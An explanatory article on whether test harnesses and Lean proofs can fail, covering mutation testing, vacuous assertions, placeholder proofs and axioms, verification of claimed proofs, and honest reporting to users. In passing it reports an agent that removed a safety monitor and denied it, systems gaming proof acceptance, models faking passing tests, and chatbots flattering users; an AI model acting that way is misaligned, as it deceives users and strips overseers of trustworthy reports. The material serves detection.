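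Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into BlindSpotEval, a scoring system described in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*. They had four language models write tests for 895 complex Java functions, using four prompting methods, which produced 14,320 sets of tests. About 72% of these were fit to score. Over a thousand of the others were placeholders whose only assertion was that true is true.

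To evaluate the assertions, the researchers changed what a function returned, for example by reversing a true-or-false result, and ran the tests again. The tests got credit if an assertion failed, but not if the program crashed with an unexpected exception, because the crash would have happened whether or not the test's author had thought about the result. Tests that caught and discarded their own assertion failures also got no credit.

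A crash can be a legitimate catch when the test is about the error. To check whether tests detected a change in exception type, Shi and colleagues swapped one type for another. They counted a catch if the new exception escaped from a test that had handled the original.

On this stricter measure, the assertions detected 84% of the changed return values and 63% of the changed exceptions. They detected 90% of changes to true-or-false results, but only 53 of the 163 changes that made the function return an object of the right kind with default contents. These scores cover only behaviour that the tests reached, not inputs the models never tried.

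BlindSpotEval also forces each condition in the code to be always true and then always false, and gives half credit to tests that detect only one of the two changes. Tests of `if` statements scored 0.45 on this measure, compared with 0.93 from a conventional tool that gave full credit for any killed mutant. The repaired harness that still has defect D would also earn half credit for `solve`, which seems about right.

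The model should check how the broken version failed in the user's harness, as well as whether it failed. The harness might print "expected True, got False" or a missing-file error. Hill reports that after a routine Windows download changed the line endings in some files, the checker still rejected all twenty altered sets of evidence. In fourteen of them, however, an error about the changed files had replaced the rejection the set was meant to trigger, and a script that looked only at exit codes did not detect the difference.

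### Deleting the checks

Mutation testing normally changes the program and leaves the tests alone. Hill instead changed the checker, which had 112 statements that could each reject a set of evidence. Hill replaced these with `pass`, one at a time, and each time ran the checker's 114 tests and tried the checker on one valid set of evidence and sixteen altered ones. Nothing failed in 75 of the 112 cases, so only 37 of the changes were detected, a score of 0.330.

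The sixteen altered sets existed to prove that the checker could reject bad evidence. On their own they caught 10 of the 112 deletions. They could not have caught more than 16, because deleting a statement changes the verdict on a set only if no other statement also rejects it, so each set can catch at most one deletion.

| Stage | Deletions caught | Score |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37 of 112 | 0.330 |
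| After fixing four known bugs | 39 of 119 | 0.328 |
| After adding a test for each unprotected refusal | 112 of 119 | 0.941 |
| After further tests and new code | 143 of 143 | 1.000 |

Fixing bugs barely changed the score. The repairs added seven new refusals, only two of them protected, and the original 112 were no better covered than before. The score rose once the project had 75 new tests, one for each refusal that was unprotected in the first round. Hill acknowledges that most of this gain was built in, because each test was written to fail when a particular statement was removed. The study did not compare these tests with the same effort spent on other kinds of tests, which might also have helped.

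The first measurement after the bug fixes showed the tests catching all 119 deletions, but this result was false because two tests were already failing before Hill deleted anything. Every run therefore failed, and every deletion counted as caught. As a positive control, the script now starts measuring only if the unmodified checker passes.

The checker, the tests and the scoring script are all Hill's, so the 0.330 doesn't estimate how good other people's checkers are. The final 1.000 doesn't mean that the checker is correct either, because an outside engineer found another false pass that this version accepts. Deleting statements can only test the refusals that somebody wrote, and in this case a refusal was missing.

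The technique is easy to apply to a user's script. The model deletes the assertion from a second copy of the harness, runs both copies with a broken `solve`, and compares the results. With the original subset-sum harness, both print "1000/1000 PASSED", so the assertion has no effect on the result. If only defect D remains, deleting the comparison changes the result for the version that always returns `False`, which shows that the comparison works.

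### What a rejection doesn't prove

An oracle can be wrong and still reject all four broken versions, because its output only has to differ from each of theirs on at least one input. Suppose `brute_force` omits the empty selection, so that it returns `False` for a target of 0. The fully repaired inputs include about 38 such targets. The oracle would be wrong on those but right on nearly all the others, and it would still reject a greedy solver.

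The positive control would expose this mistake because the set of reachable sums starts with 0, so the two functions would disagree. But if the same person wrote both functions and believed that an empty selection doesn't count, the functions would agree and both would be wrong. Working out a few answers by hand from the problem statement helps, especially for edge cases.

Rejecting a crude fault also doesn't show that the harness would catch a subtle one. For example, changing `for n in nums` to `for n in set(nums)` in the positive control makes it ignore repeated numbers, so it wrongly returns `False` for the list 5, 5 and the target 10. The repaired harness draws twelve numbers from a range of a million, and only about 6% of its runs would contain a list with a repeat. This broken version would therefore pass more than nine runs in ten. Adding the list 5, 5 with the target 10 to the harness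 by hand would catch the fault every time.

In the formula for how much a pass can tell us, *v* is the probability that the harness passes everything, and *f* is the chance that a working harness passes an incorrect implementation. One rejection for the right reason settles *v* but leaves *f* largely uncertain. Each broken version that the harness rejects lowers *f* a little, mostly for faults of the same kind, so a model with time to test only a few should choose faults that the user's method could plausibly have.

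## How does the same inspection apply to a computer-checked proof?

Even the fully repaired subset-sum harness tests only the lists it generates. A mathematical proof can cover every list, and some users now supply proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, noted that amateurs were starting to use Lean to show that their proofs were right, and that AI tools could often translate an ordinary proof into Lean for mathematicians who didn't know the language well.

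A valid Lean proof is far better evidence than a passing test script. But "it compiles with no errors" can be as uninformative as "1000/1000 PASSED", so the model should again ask whether the result would have been different if the claim were false.

### What Lean checks

Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains that Lean works in two layers. A large program, the elaborator, translates what the author wrote into elementary logical steps, and a much smaller one, the kernel, checks them. If the kernel accepts a theorem, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms (statements taken as true without proof) in the file and its imports. Neither program compares the theorem with what the user claims in English.

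Suppose the user has rewritten `solve` in Lean and wants to prove that it always gives the right answer:

```lean
def Reachable (nums : List Nat) (target : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∃ s : List Nat, s.Sublist nums ∧ s.sum = target

theorem solve_correct (nums : List Nat) (target : Nat) :
    solve nums target = true ↔ Reachable nums target := by
  sorry   -- the proof goes here
```

Under the definition, a target is reachable if some selection `s` from the list adds up to it. The theorem is that `solve` returns `true` exactly when the target is reachable. A complete proof would establish this for every list of natural numbers.

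The proof would still leave two gaps in the user's claim. The theorem is about the Lean version of `solve`, so it applies to `solver.py` only if the two programs agree. Like the harness, the theorem doesn't cover running time, so a Lean version of `brute_force` would satisfy it too.

### Five ways for a proof file to be empty

The word `sorry` in the example is a placeholder that Lean accepts as a proof of any statement, true or false. *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean, starts with a "proof" by `sorry` that 2 equals 2. The placeholder lets people postpone the hard parts of a proof, and Lean prints a warning but still compiles the file. The warning appears only on the theorem that contains `sorry`, so a main theorem can have no warning even though an earlier result it depends on is unproved.

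An added axiom has the same effect without a warning:

```lean
axiom solve_works (nums : List Nat) (target : Nat) :
    solve nums target = true ↔ Reachable nums target

theorem solve_correct (nums : List Nat) (target : Nat) :
    solve nums target = true ↔ Reachable nums target :=
  solve_works nums target
```

The axiom assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. This may be harder to spot in a real file, where the author might assume a "key lemma" and derive the result from it in a few valid steps.

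A definition can also make the theorem trivial:

```lean
def Reachable (nums : List Nat) (target : Nat) : Prop :=
  solve nums target = true
```

The theorem now states that `solve` returns `true` exactly when `solve` returns `true`, which is Defect B in another language. The proof is complete and uses no suspicious axiom, so you can only find the problem by reading the definition.

A definition may also be a placeholder that nobody replaced. In May 2025, *MENTA v6* (González, 2025) announced a Lean proof, "verified without `sorry`", that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeta function. The first person to reply pointed to a line labeled, in a Spanish comment, as a stub of the zeta function. A theorem about a stub can be valid without being about the zeta function.

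The hypotheses need reading too:

```lean
theorem solve_correct (nums : List Nat) (target : Nat)
    (h : ∀ n : Nat, n < target) :
    solve nums target = true ↔ Reachable nums target :=
  absurd (h target) (Nat.lt_irrefl target)
```

The author probably meant that every number in the list is smaller than the target, but wrote that every natural number is. No target satisfies this, because it would have to be smaller than itself, so the theorem is true of any `solve`, just as a model checker's property can hold because no request ever arrives. Hypotheses that each look reasonable can also conflict, for example that the list isn't empty, that all its numbers are positive and that they add up to zero. Rute mentions inconsistent variables declared before the theorem, so the model also needs to read the declarations above the statement. A good test is to look for one example that meets all the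 hypotheses. No example meets the hypothesis in the file, though the list 3, 9, 14 with the target 17 meets the intended one.

Finally, the file may never have compiled. Rute says this is often true of proofs written by AI or by people who won't accept that they could be wrong. Part of a project may also be missing from the build. Washburn (2025), in *Request build/review*, asked a Lean forum to review a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis with "no new axioms, no sorries", and specified that only one folder was built. That build can't reveal errors in the other folders. Such errors don't matter if the final theorem never uses those files, but they do if the user's argument depends on those files.

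Substituting a broken implementation also helps check a proof. If the user replaces `solve` with a function that always returns `true` and the file still compiles without errors, the file can't be a proof that `solve` is correct. All four empty versions above still compile after this change. A compilation error is weaker evidence that the proof is meaningful, because the proof may have failed only because it referred to a line of the old function. It is also worth trying a function that always returns `false`, which satisfies a theorem that states only that the target is reachable whenever `solve` returns `true`. A user could easily mistake that theorem for full correctness.

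When a proof has no program to replace, cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) suggests commenting out a line and rebuilding to see what a failure looks like. A failed build at least confirms that the build includes the file. The page also warns that malicious Lean code can destroy files or spoil the verification, so the precautions for running a Python harness apply too.

### Honest mistakes and possible deception

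How much checking a file needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are constructed to mislead. It counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The category describes the code, so it applies even when the user sincerely believes the result. A system trained to get proofs accepted may find a way to do so without proving anything.

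The manual sets out four checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it does | What it can newly detect |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks in the editor, or a build without errors or warnings | Confirms that the kernel accepted the theorem | An unfinished proof or a `sorry` in the theorem itself |
| `#print axioms solve_correct` | Lists the axioms behind the theorem and everything it uses | A `sorry` in an earlier result, or an added axiom |
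| `lean4checker --fresh` | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that reached the stored files without a proper check |
| `comparator` | Rechecks the proof away from the submitted code and compares its statement with a trusted one | A changed statement, or code that interferes with the check |

For most proofs, the second check should list nothing beyond `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, three standard axioms of Lean's logic. If it lists `sorryAx`, some part of the proof is missing. If it lists `Lean.trustCompiler`, the proof relies on the result of a compiled program. This can be legitimate, but it requires trusting much more software, and the two stricter checks can't verify such a proof. People can rely on a compiled program without realising it, as the mathematician Boris Alexeev admitted in the discussion that Rute started.

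This command is also more reliable than searching for the word `sorry`. In the same discussion, Niels Voss recalled that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean, were invalid. An old version of Lean had a bug that could fill a gap with `sorry` and give no warning. Listing the axioms would have revealed the `sorry`.

None of the first three checks would notice the circular definition of `Reachable` or the impossible hypothesis. The fourth, a comparison tool, can detect both if someone has written the correct statement separately. It works like this:

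1. Someone the reader trusts writes a short "challenge file" with the definitions and the theorem, using `sorry` as the proof. For subset sum, the file would include `solve`, the proper definition of `Reachable` and `solve_correct`.
2. They name the theorem to compare and the axioms the proof may use, normally the standard three.
3. The tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data.
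4. Outside the sandbox, it runs the exported proof through the kernel and checks that the theorem matches the trusted statement and uses only the permitted axioms.

The `sorry` in the challenge file is harmless because the file only states what is to be proved. A model that flagged every `sorry` would raise a false alarm here.

The comparison is reliable only if the challenge file is correct. If the user copies the circular definition into it, both files contain the same mistake and the tool reports a match. The model should therefore write the statement from the user's own words before reading the submitted one, much as it would work out expected answers before reading `solve`. If the result matters, someone who knows the subject should check the model's statement.

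The kernel is software and can have bugs, which AI agents are good at finding. After Lean's developers published two reports on kernel faults in August 2026, they made rechecking much easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command, `lake check`, that rechecks a project in a sandbox, and an option that adds four other kernels. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, and compiler bugs remain possible, so the developers also made a version in another programming language, called con-ron. All of these kernels would have to accept a false proof for it to go undetected.

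### Standards for famous problems

In December 2025, Rute complained that the Lean community had no clear standard for accepting a proof of an important theorem from someone it had no reason to trust. Rute wanted published guidance, a well-tested comparison tool and challenge files for open problems. An extra axiom might be acceptable if it isolated a known result that was too hard to formalise, but in Rute's view each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

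Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, doubted that guidance would reach the people who most needed it, because they would believe their chatbot instead. Patrick Stevens replied that users could paste the community's guidance page into the chatbot, which might then detect that its proof was unfinished. Nobody in the discussion tested this, but it takes almost no effort to try, and a model that already has the checks can apply them without being given the page.

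Alexeev thought misformalisation, a formal statement that doesn't mean what its author intended, was the biggest problem in honest cases. Timothy Chow pointed out that this is much easier to guard against for a well-known conjecture than for an arbitrary lemma in a new paper. Experts can agree on the wording of a famous conjecture in advance, but a referee has to compare the lemma's Lean version with the paper, even if the author is cooperative.

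By November 2026 Buzzard had written his own guidance on how to interpret such claims, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena project's blog. Xataka summarises its four questions: is the statement correct, does the code compile, does it prove exactly that statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? Buzzard's post notes that about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI had released the month before came with some Lean code, and that nobody had yet systematically run the tests on them.

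### The Riemann hypothesis

Those questions became useful for a much larger proof eight days later. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It has 17 million lines of Lean, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimates is more than humans have ever written in the language. No person could read it all, but the formal statement, a definition named `RiemannHypothesis`, takes only two lines. The hypothesis, as defined there, is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros that mathematicians have always excluded. The function has no value at 1 in ordinary mathematics,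 but Lean has to assign it a value there, so the statement excludes 1 too.

Alpöge took this definition from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, rather than writing it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it the year before. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on prime numbers in arithmetic progressions. This is good evidence that its functions behave as they should, because a stub would be unlikely to support such a theorem.

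The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified the proof as correct on all four of Buzzard's criteria. Experts had vetted the statement, and dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. A separate file that imported only Mathlib isolated the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several kernels written in different programming languages then accepted the export.

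Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published a detailed log of one set of checks, including these:

| Possible problem | What the check found |
|---|---|
| Files that don't compile | All 175,187 modules compiled without errors |
| Placeholders or added axioms | The five main theorems use only the three standard axioms |
| An altered definition in the library | All 8,322 compiled Mathlib files match the official copies byte for byte |
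| A different theorem | All five theorems match the challenge file |
| A fault in one kernel | Two independently written kernels accepted the whole export |

The check in the third row corresponds to looking for a patch in a Python harness. Without it, the name `RiemannHypothesis` could in principle have referred to something easier. According to thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge had said that the formal proof was "without assumptions". The log supports this, since the proof adds no axioms and the theorem has no hypotheses beyond those in the definition.

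Sutherland also recorded results that were neither passes nor failures. An older copy of con-leche stopped with exit code 2 because it didn't support one construction in the proof, and the log lists this as "declined". A newer copy accepted the proof in just over three minutes. Another checker reached its default step limit on five modules, which passed when Sutherland raised the limit.

Some of Sutherland's slower runs were unfinished at the time of the communities' announcement. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, says that in that log the official kernel was still checking the full export on 22 November. The kernel had already accepted every module separately, and the communities list it among the checkers that accepted the export, so the delay doesn't cast doubt on the result. Sutherland ran the checks using Claude Code, a tool from the company whose AI found the proof. This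 matters little, because the kernels determined the results and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the runs from the published files.

### When the theorem and the claim differ

The Riemann hypothesis was the easy case in Chow's sense, because its formal statement was short, public and written before the proof. Two other results from 2026 were harder to match to their descriptions.

In September OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof as its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean proof therefore supports the theorem but not the paper's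 argument. A user's essay and Lean file may also not correspond, so the model should say which one the kernel has checked.

The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is about the theorem itself. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense, which is part of another famous prize problem. Five outside physicists checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they declared themselves satisfied on 10 November.

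*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, calls the announcement extremely misleading. It quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also proves further properties of the theory. Roughly, a weak existence proof shows that a series of approximations has some limit without showing that the limit has those properties. Woit says OpenAI's theorem is of this kind.

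Woit's objection doesn't depend on any error in the Lean proof. The kernel can accept all million lines and the announcement can still be overstated, so running more kernels wouldn't settle the disagreement. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the official one, clause by clause. A user's own conjecture may have no official statement, so the model has to ask the user what they mean by each definition and hypothesis.

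## What should the model tell the user?

After reading the harness and running a broken `solve` through it, the model has to tell the user what it found. The user probably still thinks "1000/1000 PASSED" means the algorithm works.

### What each finding supports

| Finding | What the model can say |
|---|---|
| The harness can't fail | "This result doesn't tell us whether `solve` works." |
| The repaired harness rejects `solve` | "`solve` gives the wrong answer for this list and target." |
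| The repaired harness passes `solve` | "`solve` was right on 1,000 random lists of twelve numbers up to a million." |
| The model can't tell whether the harness can fail | "I couldn't work out whether this check can fail, because..." |

Users can easily mistake the statement in the top row for "your algorithm is wrong", so the model should add that the claim is as likely to be true as it was before the run. An empty harness may be slight evidence against the claim, since people with sound results may write better tests. But it means little if a chatbot wrote the script, and repairing the harness gives much better evidence within minutes.

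If the repaired harness rejects `solve`, the model should confirm the right answer by a separate method before reporting the failure, because the oracle could be wrong. A confirmed wrong answer doesn't refute the idea behind `solve`, since the cause may be a typo. The user can fix the code and try again with a fresh seed.

A pass supports the claim only for inputs like the ones tested, so "verified" is too strong a word for it.

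### A reply for the subset-sum harness

Suppose the model has run the original script in a sandbox with a `solve` that always returns `True`. It could then write:

> Your script would print "1000/1000 PASSED" even if `solve` were wrong, so we don't know yet whether it works. The clearest problem is this line:
>
> ```python
> assert (actual == expected, "wrong answer")
> ```
>
> The outer parentheses turn the comparison and the message into a pair, which Python always counts as true.
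>
> To check, I copied your folder and replaced `solve` with a function that always returns `True`, which is wrong for the list 3, 9, 14 and the target 10, for example. The script still printed "1000/1000 PASSED".
>
> Fixing that line isn't enough, because the end of the script replaces `brute_force` with `solve`, the `except` block discards errors, and every target is reachable. To fix all of this, you could replace everything from `def run_tests():` down with this:
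>
> ```python
> def run_tests():
>     random.seed(42)    # change this number for the final run
>     for _ in range(1000):
>         nums = [random.randint(1, 10**6) for _ in range(12)]
>         target = sum(random.sample(nums, random.randint(0, 12)))
>         target += random.randint(0, 1)    # about half become unreachable
>         expected = brute_force(nums, target)
>         actual = solve(nums, target)
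>         assert actual == expected, f"wrong on {nums}, target {target}"
>     print("1000/1000 PASSED")
>
> run_tests()
> ```
>
> The always-`True` function fails this version. I haven't tried your own `solve` on it yet, because I'd like us to agree first on what the result would mean. A pass would be good evidence that `solve` gives right answers on short lists like these, but it wouldn't show that `solve` is fast.
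>
> A much stronger result would be for `solve` to find the hidden selection in lists of 200 numbers, each about 60 digits long, within a few minutes. If it can do that, I'd suggest showing it to a specialist.

The reply gives the user something to check at each step and contains no guesses about why the script has these faults. It also commits the user and the model to an interpretation before either knows the result.

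If the model instead says "Great news, I ran your script and all 1,000 tests passed!", it accurately reports what the script printed, but the user will take this as confirmation that the algorithm is correct.

Another poor reply would be "This script was rigged, so your claim is fraudulent." The model can't know that from the code. The user also doesn't learn which line to fix and has a good reason to stop reading.

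### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the company's document on how its models should behave. One of the document's five core values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. For a test harness, that means telling the user which code the model has only read and which it has run.

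*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also doesn't want a model to tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This rules out the "great news" reply.

A user may also ask the model to "just make the tests pass". Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a similar example from the new Spec. A user tells the model to get a $150 airline change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service says that only bereaved travellers are exempt. The model must not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. By the same reasoning, if `solve` gives wrong answers, the model should report them instead of wrapping the loop in `try` and `except`.

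That airline example is easy because hardly anyone would defend inventing a death. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Deleting a failing test is a harder case, because it is sometimes right: the test can be wrong. The model then has to explain why it thinks the test is wrong and what is no longer tested.

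Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says that Claude should avoid creating false impressions, including through technically true statements and selective emphasis. "All 1,000 tests passed" can create a false impression when the tests cannot fail. Claude may answer questions within a framework without endorsing it if the presumption is clear from context, as when it explains what a tarot card means. On that basis, a user who asks only what the script printed could get a literal answer. But most users who ask about a test result assume that the test works, so the literal answer needs a warning.

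Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to placate someone. "The tests could be made more robust" would be such an answer if the model knows that the tests can't fail. Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", and it can still be tactful about how the fault came about.

These documents describe intentions, and both companies acknowledge that their models may fall short of them. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Spec, but it came out in March, seven months before the current version. Constantin also reports that OpenAI had recently disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A user therefore shouldn't have to take the model's word that it ran an experiment. The reply should include the broken function and the printed output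 so the user can repeat the run.

### When the user insists

A user who has worked on an idea for months may reject the finding that a check cannot fail. They may say that they have run the script hundreds of times, that another chatbot confirmed the result, or that the model hasn't understood the theory. None of these answers changes whether the check can fail. People defend false results about as firmly as true ones, so insistence alone is very weak evidence that a claim is right.

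Models may still give in to the user. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025), a guide on the forum LessWrong, warns readers not to take a critical verdict back to the chatbot that helped with the idea, because it will probably convince them that the criticism is wrong. Even a new model may start agreeing with the user in a long discussion, once it is clear what the user wants. Asking repeatedly is a poor safeguard for the same reason, as Allan Brooks found.

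This advice comes from experience and doesn't show how often models yield to pressure. The experiments by Shahriar and colleagues don't show this either, because they varied the sentences that introduced the code, not the pressure on a model that had already given its verdict.

Before changing its verdict, the model can consider whether anything in the user's message would change the outcome of the always-`True` experiment. "I'm certain it works" would not, but "You tested last week's file" might, so in that case the model should run the new file. If the user disputes the result itself, the model can offer to repeat the run or let the user do it.

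The model should also be willing to back down, because its objection may be one of the false alarms that Jin and Chen measured. If the user points out a restriction that makes the objection irrelevant, the model should explicitly withdraw it and say which of its other findings still stand.

### Hard cases

A model that can't run code should say so in its reply, and present its conclusion as a prediction. For the subset-sum harness, it can ask the user to copy the folder and replace the contents of `solver.py` in the copy with two lines:

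```python
def solve(nums, target):
    return True
```

The model then predicts that the script will print "1000/1000 PASSED" and asks for the complete output. If the output differs, the model has misread the script and should start again from that output.

When the harness is too long to read in full, the model can still work backwards from the success message and try some broken implementations. It should tell the user which files it read and which it didn't. For example, it could usefully report, "The harness rejected a function that always returns `True`, but I haven't read the 4,000 lines that generate the inputs." Saying "The harness looks fine" would claim more than the model knows.

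Some users will refuse any change to their script, as they are entitled to, and the model can then put the repaired test in a separate file. thezvi summarises OpenAI's approach as warning people about a mistake but letting them make it. According to the passages thezvi quotes, the model should help users reflect, but should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made.

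The case is harder if the same user then asks for a press release saying that 1,000 tests verified the algorithm. Anthropic's honesty rules cover only what Claude itself sincerely asserts, so drafting text for someone else falls under its rules on avoiding harm. The press release could mislead readers, who might perhaps lose money. The model can decline to write that the tests verified the algorithm and offer an accurate sentence instead, such as "the author has not yet tested the algorithm with a script capable of detecting errors".

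Sometimes a defect looks deliberate. The patch at the bottom of the subset-sum script is the most suspicious of the five, because someone had to write it specially. The model can describe what the patch does and ask what it was for, since there may be an innocent reason. If the user admits wanting to mislead a buyer, the model should refuse to help with that. Even then, it doesn't need to speculate about motives in the technical findings.

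Finally, the user may have a real result despite the bad test. Someone can have a good mathematical idea and very little experience with Python. This user gains most from the repair, because a specialist who opened the original script might stop reading at the assertion. A chatbot's help is also not a reason to dismiss an idea, as eggsyntax points out.

### How much suspicion is fair?

Auditing everything takes time and produces false alarms, and most people who ask for help with a test have made no grand claim. For example, a student who asks why a loop is slow doesn't need an explanation of vacuous passes.

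The depth of the audit should depend on the claim and on what the user plans to do with it. The user's apparent credibility is a poor guide, because experts can misplace parentheses too. The always-`True` run is quick enough to use whenever someone cites a harness as evidence for a discovery. If they plan to publish, spend money or alert the authorities, it makes sense to trace every patch and input as well. A model that does this for everyone with a similar claim isn't treating anyone as a suspect, and it can briefly tell the user so.

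Tone matters as well. One reader recognised their own project in eggsyntax's list of warning signs and later described feeling crushed and humiliated. They half-convinced themselves that the guide didn't apply to them, and kept working. This is one person's account, but it suggests that people can always dismiss a general warning by deciding they are the exception. A warning is harder to dismiss when it points to a specific line in the harness and shows a wrong function that passes.

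### What the user can do alone

Users can run the always-`True` experiment without any AI. For a second opinion on the whole project, eggsyntax recommends a leading model that hasn't seen it before, preferably on a new account, with memory and personalisation turned off. The user attaches a document with the evidence and doesn't mention whose work it is, because models tend to validate work that a user presents as their own. Using the suggested prompt, the user asks for a short summary, a judgement of whether the work is valid and new, any mathematical errors, and a probability for each hypothesis about the project.

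eggsyntax also tells users to decide how much weight the answer deserves before they read it. Otherwise it is too easy to dismiss a critical one.

When a claim comes with a script, it would help to attach the script without its output and ask, "What incorrect program would pass this test?" The user can check the answer by running the test on that program.

Asking more than one model is also worthwhile. When a reader tried the guide's prompt on their own essay about ageing, Gemini 2.5 Pro called the essay excellent and insightful, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave its scientific novelty 2 out of 10. A user who had asked only Gemini would have missed the low score. Both models are now old, though, and one essay is very little evidence.

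The guide's next step is to write down a specific, measurable prediction, register it publicly, and run an experiment that would expose the claim if it were false. eggsyntax warns that people can fool themselves here by running an experiment that couldn't falsify the key claims, and the subset-sum script has this fault. This step doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics, including the claim that `solve` runs in polynomial time.

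A commenter on the guide objected that plenty of good science doesn't follow these steps, and said it is better to ask whether the person knows the state of the art in their field. For subset sum, the user can start by comparing `solve` with the textbook table method.
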